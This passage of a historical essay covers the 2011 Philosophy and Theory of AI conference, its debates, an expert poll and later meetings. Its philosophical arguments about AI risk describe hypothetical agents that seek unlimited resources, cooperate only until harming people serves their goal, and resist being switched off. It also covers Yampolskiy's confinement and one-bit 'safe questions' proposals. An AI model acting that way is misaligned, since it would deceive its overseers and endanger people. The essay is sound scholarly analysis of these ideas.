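One of his examples is an agent with the limited and seemingly harmless final goal of making 32 paperclips. Suppose it is 99.9% certain that it has made 32 good ones. If it always chooses the action with the highest expected success, it should check them, which might raise the figure to 99.99%, and then check again. Each check brings less benefit than the last, but the benefit never quite reaches zero. If checking has no downside that matters to the agent, it will keep acquiring resources for more checks.

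People would then be in danger because they might try to stop the agent and because their bodies are made of matter it could use. Its good behaviour beforehand would be little reassurance, since an agent that cooperates only to serve its goal will stop cooperating once harming people serves that goal better.

The paperclip example works only if the agent has no reason to stop. A designer might avoid the problem by penalizing the agent for using resources or by telling it to accept 99.9% certainty. So the example shows how a modest goal could lead to unlimited demand for resources, but not that it usually would.

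Bostrom thought that people could still predict some of what a superintelligence would do. For example, if its makers had copied a human brain, it might inherit human motives. Sandberg discussed whether such copying, called whole brain emulation, is feasible. It would reproduce the working of a brain part by part, without necessarily requiring an understanding of the whole, and a central question is how small the parts must be. Below some level of detail, the smaller processes may average out, so a model can omit them. But if every level affects the ones above it, no model that stops at some level will work. Sandberg saw no fundamental obstacle in 2011, but he warned that such forecasts are unreliable and hoped that experiments could soon settle the question of levels.

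### The objection about two kinds of intelligence

One of Bostrom's later critics was the conference's own organiser, who had edited the journal issue in which *The Superintelligent Will* appeared. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set out the usual argument that AI might cause human extinction as two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
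2. An agent with any level of intelligence can have any goal.

They accepted both premises but thought the argument was invalid because "intelligence" meant something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, the whole range of human abilities extended beyond the human level. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach whatever goal one is given.

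If both premises are about general intelligence, the machine should be able to reflect on its goals, because people can. Someone raised to count grains of sand might come to see there are better things to do. Müller and Cannon therefore thought the orthogonality thesis would need substantial new arguments.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, it is unclear why the machine is dangerous. Programs already play Go better than any person, but they threaten nobody because they have no information about anything beyond the board. A dangerous version would have to consider the wider world and realise, for example, that it cannot win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon asked why a machine that can think this could not also think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They considered it arbitrary to allow one thought and exclude the other.

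They ended by admitting that they might be wrong and that the stakes justified more work. They also accepted that a capable machine without general intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly. Cannon posted *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* on the online forum LessWrong and asked readers to look for mistakes.

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied the same year in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent machine could reflect on its goal, but its only standard for comparing that goal with others would be the goal itself. A machine built to maximise paperclips, considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead, would choose whichever goal led to more paperclips, which would usually be its existing one.

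He treated the Go program similarly. It could consider whether killing everybody would be bad, other things being equal, but if "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", the answer is no. The machine would reject the moral claim as it would the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, and greater intelligence would only make it less likely to accept something false.

A machine would change its goal in some special cases. Häggström imagined a paperclip maximiser facing a more powerful AI, which threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and offers a mountain of paperclips if it agrees. Changing its goal would then produce more paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström had discussed such cases in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020). These cases are counterexamples only to a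 strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any goal can be combined with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment. A weaker form requires only that a suitable environment exists for the combination.

Häggström conceded that his reply would fail if moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and discovering them would compel it to act accordingly. He doubted that all three conditions hold, and pointed out that the correct morality might favour human extinction. He also admitted that his reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal.

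The disagreement seems to depend on this assumption. If a machine has one fixed goal, Häggström is right that being able to question that goal gives the machine no reason to abandon it. His reply is weaker for a machine whose goals are vague or in conflict, as human goals often are, because reflection could then change what it does. Replacing the word "intelligence" would not settle this, although *General purpose intelligence*, an online defence of the orthogonality thesis, suggests "efficiency" as a term with fewer connotations.

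A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, makes a different complaint, that people use an argument that hostile AI is possible as if it showed that hostile AI is likely. This is a fair criticism of some uses of the thesis, and Bostrom's footnote supports it. Estimating the risk also requires evidence about the goals that developers are likely to give AI systems, by design or by accident.

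More recently, Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence are too weak to support the case for existential risk. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects a sharp separation between intelligence and values because what an organism learns depends on what it needs. Experiments add little so far. *Propensity Inference* (2026) tested 23 language models with goals drawn at random from a set of eight and found the effect of the particular goal hard to interpret.

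### Yampolskiy's case against machine ethics

Yampolskiy's talk on Monday was about what he called the Singularity Paradox, the fear that superintelligent machines will be "too dumb to possess commonsense". A machine that fills the world with paperclips would be an example. He reviewed proposals from philosophy, mathematics, economics, computer science and robotics for dealing with the problem.

On Tuesday Yampolskiy gave a talk titled "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering: Why Machine Ethics is a Wrong Approach". Machine ethics is the project of building machines that make moral decisions or follow moral rules. In his paper for the conference volume, *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (2013), which Müller edited, Yampolskiy complained that researchers mostly just repeated the need for machine ethics and argued over which moral code to install. They had proposed Kantian,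 utilitarian and Jewish ethics, among others. He thought no choice could satisfy all of humanity, because people disagree about morality.

He also argued that copying human moral behaviour would set the standard too low, because people sometimes act immorally. He wanted machines that are "inherently safe and law abiding" rather than machines that debate right and wrong.

Yampolskiy's main challenge to engineers concerned machines that improve themselves. If an AI can design a better AI, which designs a better one in turn, a safety mechanism in the original has to keep working after thousands of generations without human help. He therefore wanted each generation to produce a proof of its own safety that outsiders could check. A single bug could undo the guarantee, and a hardware fault might introduce one after the design was finished. He acknowledged that some people think the problem has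 no solution, or none that anyone could prove correct, and he did not offer a solution.

In the meantime he suggested confining an advanced AI and asking it only "safe questions", ones that people could answer without its help. For example, a scientist might have two possible cures for cancer that seem equally likely to work and would each take three years to test. The AI could say which to try first. Its answer needs only one bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message, and following bad advice would be no worse than guessing wrong. Armstrong, who spoke next, argued more generally that restricting an AI to answering questions would not be enough to make it safe without other precautions.

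Yampolskiy also wanted review boards like those for medical research. They would assess AI projects and could restrict or ban work that might lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning a system able to solve problems of every kind. He made an exception for safety research. Developers would have to show that a project was acceptable before going ahead.

Yampolskiy's argument against machine ethics is less convincing than his argument for safety research. To prove that a machine is safe, an engineer must first define harm and decide whose interests count, and people disagree about that too, as well as about what the law should be. Yampolskiy's proposal was milder than his title suggests, since he wanted scientific work on safety to supplement the philosophical discussion.

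He was more uncompromising about rights for robots. He wrote that machines should be "inferior by design" and that people should be free to destroy them, because machines either cannot feel pain or can be designed not to. He cited a paper by Mark Bishop, another of the speakers, for the claim that machines cannot feel pain. Yet earlier in his own paper he had warned that experiments on general AI might be unethical because such a system could be conscious and suffer. Designing machines without feelings would resolve the conflict only if engineers knew how to do it.

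Scheutz was more careful, and wanted to define mental concepts in terms of what a system's architecture can do, so that researchers would have something to test before they discussed its moral status. Anderson described a robot that seems to meet the usual conditions for having thoughts about the world but runs into a difficulty he called the composition problem. He argued that the only way out may be to reverse this order and establish first that the robot deserves moral consideration.

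### Moor's last-step fallacy

James Moor gave the final keynote, "Robots and Real World Ethics". The talk has no abstract, and the main account of it is a single sentence in Müller's report. Moor warned against a "last step fallacy" in computer ethics, the reasoning that because fully responsible artificial agents may never exist, researchers should not take the first step towards robot ethics.

This is a mistake because a robot that carries medicine around a hospital ought to give way to patients, and its designers can work on that now, even if nobody could ever hold a robot responsible for failing to do it. Moor's warning is also compatible with Dreyfus's argument about the first-step fallacy, since researchers can begin without assuming that the last step is possible.

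Yampolskiy did not commit the fallacy, although he had called machine ethics the wrong approach a few hours earlier. He rejected "Full Ethical Agents", a term from a 2006 article by Moor, as unnecessary and undesirable, but he did not claim that they were impossible, and he wanted engineers to start work on safety immediately. He could accept the hospital robot's rule about patients as a safety feature, while Moor could call it a first step in robot ethics.

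Yampolskiy and Moor may still have disagreed about choices that no simple rule settles, such as which patient a robot should go to first when two call at once. Yampolskiy held that a machine should never be in a position to make a non-trivial moral judgement about people, so he would presumably leave the choice to a nurse. Someone who wants to develop robot ethics step by step could let the machine make some of these choices. Müller's sentence does not show how many of them Moor would have left to the machine.

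### Was the "singularity" becoming respectable?

In the same report Müller saw "a move towards respectability for a discussion of 'singularity'", and named Dreyfus, Bostrom, Sandberg and Yampolskiy. The following year he called the singularity a "now acceptable notion". The list of names makes the trend look larger than it was, because Dreyfus discussed the singularity to attack it and Sandberg's abstract is mostly about whether brain emulation would work. Müller was also judging a conference whose invited speakers he had helped to choose.

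Some better evidence supports his view. Yampolskiy's two talks and Armstrong's had all passed anonymous review, and Yampolskiy wrote that AI safety had "slowly started to appear in mainstream publications". He was an advocate for the subject, but he also thought it still needed its own journals and conferences. Four of the 52 talks were about the risks of advanced AI, which gave the subject a small place at a philosophy conference. David Davenport, who spoke on neural networks, mentioned killer robots and robot revolts in his abstract but left the consequences of AI for "another day", because researchers first had to show that AI could be done.

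## What followed: two publications, a poll of experts and a continuing series

### The journal issue and the Springer volume

Müller announced two publications for early 2012. The invited papers would fill a double issue of the journal *Minds and Machines*, and Springer would publish a book of papers from the conference. Both came out some months late. According to PT-AI, the journal issue appeared in May 2012 as volume 22, number 2. It was a single issue instead of the planned double issue, and in his introduction Müller presented five papers, by Dreyfus, Bostrom, O'Regan, Shagrir, and Gomila with two co-authors.

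Eight of the 13 invited talks are therefore missing, including Pfeifer's and Moor's keynotes. Müller did not explain why. The gap matters most for Moor's talk, which has no abstract either.

For the Springer volume, authors whose abstracts had passed the first review had to get a full paper through a second one. The book has 30 papers, compared with 39 section talks at the conference. Bach's two talks and Cappuccio's reply to Dreyfus are not among them, but Müller did not report how many authors failed the second review and how many never sent a paper. He arranged the book in three parts:

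- "Computation and Method" (8 papers) includes Miłkowski on the limits of computational explanation, and Nasuto and Bishop on zombie mice.
- "Cognition" (15 papers) runs from Sandberg on brain emulation to a case study of unmanned underwater vehicles.
- "Ethics and Society" (7 papers) includes Armstrong, Anderson and both of Yampolskiy's papers.

All four talks on the risks of advanced AI were published, three in the book and Bostrom's in the journal, compared with about two thirds of all the talks. The subject therefore made up a slightly larger share of the publications (4 of 35 papers) than of the conference (4 of 52 talks).

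Müller opened the book with almost the same essay he had written for the journal. He saw the discussion about the future of AI going in three directions. The first continues from AI's technical successes and returns to the old dream of a universal intelligence. The second rejects the classical view, especially its reliance on representations, and stresses the role of the body. The third starts from work in other fields, such as neuroscience, or looks for intelligence in systems wider than a single agent. He also listed a "bewildering mass of questions", including "Revive neural networks in a new form?" AI researchers soon did revive them, but Müller gave the idea no more space than the others.

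Gerardo Simari reviewed Müller's volume for *ACM Computing Reviews* in December 2012. He called it "a very broad and interesting collection" and a valuable reference for researchers in AI, philosophy and the many fields that influence them. Springer quotes these words on its sales page, which is unlikely to include any criticism he made.

The download figures all come from the organiser. The conference website puts downloads of the Springer volume at about 15,000 a year. On the 2017 meeting's *General Information* page, Müller wrote that the 2011 and 2013 papers had "apparently" reached 115,000 downloads between them. By 2021 he put the total at over 350,000, with the 2017 papers added. Publishers often count each chapter separately. If Springer did so here, 15,000 downloads a year would be about 500 per paper, and there would be far fewer readers than the total suggests.

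### The poll of experts

Müller and Bostrom also used the conference's participant list for a survey, published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked four groups when machines would match people at most jobs and whether the result would be good for humanity. They told respondents that the answers would also be used in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014.

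They wanted a definition based on what a machine can do, without terms like "singularity", which might attract some respondents and annoy others. They settled on "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine that could do the work of "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. They later conceded that "most" was ambiguous, because it could mean most kinds of job or the jobs that most people have.

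The PT-AI participants received the questions in November 2012, a year after the meeting. The second group had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in Oxford in December 2012; Müller and Bostrom organised one and hosted the other. The third group was the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (EETN), and the fourth was the 100 most cited living authors in AI. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. The years in the table are medians among respondents who named a year. The last column is the sum of the average probabilities for an "on balance bad" and an "extremely bad" outcome.

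| Group | Answered | 10% | 50% | 90% | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 35% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 36% |
| EETN | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 19% |
| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 31% |

Müller and Bostrom described the PT-AI group as mostly theorists, often critical of claims that AI would progress easily. Yet the group's median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was two years earlier than that of the most cited authors. The two groups differed more on the outcome. The PT-AI respondents gave a 41% chance that HLMI would be good for humanity, the lowest of any group, and an 18% chance that it would be an "existential catastrophe". The most cited authors gave 60% and 8%. The PT-AI group also gave a median 60% chance that machines would greatly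 surpass people in most professions within 30 years of HLMI, compared with 50% from the most cited authors.

The questionnaire also asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, and respondents could tick several. Cognitive science came first with 48%, while neural networks had 40%, large datasets 36%, embodied systems 35% and logic-based systems 21%. The groups were divided only on whole brain emulation, which 46% of the AGI group and none of the most cited authors chose. Müller and Bostrom had wondered whether believers in embodiment would expect HLMI later than others, but they found no link.

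The poll may have missed people who thought the question foolish. Dreyfus refused to answer and allowed Müller and Bostrom to print his reply, in which he called the questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time". To learn what other non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom chose 11 at random from the PT-AI group and 17 from the most cited authors, and urged them by personal email to respond. One more person from the PT-AI group and two of the cited authors did.

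The two cited authors expected HLMI earlier than their group had. The PT-AI participant expected it earlier than the PT-AI group's mean but later than its median. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they had found no support for the worry, though three answers were too few to be confident.

Of the 11 PT-AI non-respondents the researchers pressed for an answer, one replied, and that reply is less reassuring than the paper suggests. The person's date for a 50% chance was 55 years later than the group's median, and the poll's headline figures are medians. The group's mean was 2092, but a few people who named very distant years had pulled it up. The ten who still did not answer may have been the most sceptical.

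Müller and Bostrom left answers of "never" out of the medians, which also made the dates earlier. Respondents could tick "never" instead of naming a year, and 28 did so for the 90% question. Counting these answers as later than any year would have made the overall date later than 2075. Only seven people ticked "never" for the 50% question, although about 30 had said that no method would ever contribute to HLMI. Some of these people may have misread one of the questions or left the dates blank.

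The overall date of 2040 for a 50% chance needs similar caution, because 42% of the answers came from the AGI group, whose members were committed to building general intelligence. The other three groups gave 2048 or 2050.

Another concern is who counted as an expert. The 88 people on the PT-AI list included about 15 from the PhiloWeb workshop, whose subject was the Web, and Müller and Bostrom said that a number of the non-respondents came from that workshop. If none of the 15 answered, the response rate among the rest was 59% instead of 49%. Only 20 of all 170 respondents gave philosophy as their main discipline, compared with 107 for computer science. Even if all 20 were in the PT-AI group, philosophers gave less than half of its answers. Working in AI also doesn't necessarily make someone good at forecasting it. Müller and Bostrom noted that predictions tend to fall about 25 years ahead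 no matter when people are asked, and the overall median in their own poll was 27 or 28 years ahead.

They answered such doubts by saying they had wanted to "gauge the perception", not to produce well-founded predictions. They still concluded that people should study the risks of superintelligence before it is too late. This argument requires only a serious chance that such machines will arrive and do harm, so it does not depend much on whether the median is 2040 or 2050.

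Some forecasters now expect such machines much sooner. The AI Futures Project, which published the "AI 2027" scenario, thinks AI could overtake the best human experts within a few years. That is a higher standard than HLMI, which only requires matching a typical person in most professions. If the group is right, the PT-AI participants' date of 2048 was much too late.

Müller and Bostrom put the raw data and comments on the conference website and hoped to repeat the questionnaire. By November 2026 PT-AI's page for the poll had only a reference to the 2016 paper.

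### The later conferences and EUCog

The series continued in Oxford (2013), Leeds (2017), Gothenburg (2021), Erlangen (2023) and Amsterdam (2025). Müller organised all of these meetings, several of them with colleagues, and held posts at Oxford, Leeds and Erlangen when the conference met there.

The Oxford meeting filled some of the gaps in the first programme. The speakers included Daniel Dennett, the leading AI researcher Stuart Russell, and Michael Wheeler, whose name had disappeared from the list of keynote speakers in 2011. Müller's announcement, *PT-AI 2013*, reports 34 accepted papers and a rejection rate of 66%, which implies about 100 submissions. He had published no such figure for Thessaloniki. He promised the papers for early 2014, but the volume, which includes the poll, is dated 2016. The Leeds meeting was also meant to prepare an *Oxford Handbook of the Philosophy of Artificial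 Intelligence*, due in 2019. Müller's research centre in Erlangen, PAIR, still listed the handbook as under contract in 2026.

The topics changed slowly. In Gothenburg the philosopher David Papineau spoke about GPT-3, a large language model, but the themes listed in PT-AI's *General Information* for 2021 still included embodiment, the frame problem and symbol grounding. The 2025 call for papers, PhilEvents' *Biannual Conference on the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, omits all three and lists machine learning, AI and authorship, bias, consciousness and the future of work. Six of the 30 people on the 2011 programme committee, including Gomila and Shagrir, were on it again in 2025.

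EUCog, which had helped pay for the first meeting, also co-sponsored the Oxford meeting, according to its outreach site. The network later became an association of about 1,000 members, chaired by Müller (Chrisley, Müller and colleagues, 2017, *Proceedings of EUCognition 2016*). It continued to hold conferences on building cognitive systems. Its Vienna conference in December 2016 received 49 submissions. Chrisley and Sloman, who had both been invited speakers in Thessaloniki, contributed a paper on what a machine's architecture would need for consciousness. The association met again in Zurich in November 2017, and people were still posting to EUCog's news list in September 2025.

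### The society and the change of name

The association that Müller had promised in 2011 appeared twelve years later, under a different name. Guido Löhr, a philosopher in Amsterdam, writes that the Society for the Philosophy of AI and its journal, *Philosophy of AI*, both came out of the Erlangen conference in December 2023. The journal's *About the Journal* page gives the same date for the society, although an earlier version of the page gives January 2024 as the date the journal was founded. Löhr and Müller co-edit the journal, and Müller chairs the society.

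The society does what Müller had said the association would do, organising the conferences and supporting work in the field, with a mailing list, no membership fees and as little bureaucracy as possible. It is less clear whether its founders were following his plan. Löhr does not mention 2011 in his editorial for the journal's first volume. He attributes the journal to the subject's recent growth, which had brought new professorships and research centres but no dedicated journal. The circle of organisers remains small, since PAIR describes the society, the journal and the conference series as "founded and run by PAIR members".

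The conference probably changed its name at about the same time. The Gothenburg meeting was still called "Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence". PhilPeople's *Past events* lists the Erlangen meeting as "Philosophy of AI (PhAI) 2023", and Löhr also calls it PhAI, but the series website still labels it PT-AI. An older copy of the site, PT-AI's *Philosophy of AI Conference (PhAI 2025)*, lists even the Amsterdam meeting under the old name. By then the new name was official and appeared in the Society for the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence's *6th Conference on “Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence” (PhAI 2025)*.

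The journal's first volume came out in 2025 and opens with a paper on whether AI will destroy humanity. Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne break the argument for doom into two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that they would then destroy humanity. They classify the ways either premise could fail, which they call "survival stories". Four replies follow, then a response from the three philosophers. By contrast, risk had been a small subject in Thessaloniki.

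Another exchange in the volume is about the older question of how a machine's symbols can mean anything. Steffen Koch argues that a large language model's words can refer to things in the world because they inherit their reference from the human texts the model learned from. Mitchell Green thinks this depends on a controversial theory of reference. He proposes that such models use language in a more modest sense, by performing a rudimentary kind of speech act.

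A seventh meeting, PhAI 2027, is in preparation. By November 2026 the menu on PT-AI's home page had entries for it, including a call for abstracts, a programme and travel, but the page gave no date or place.
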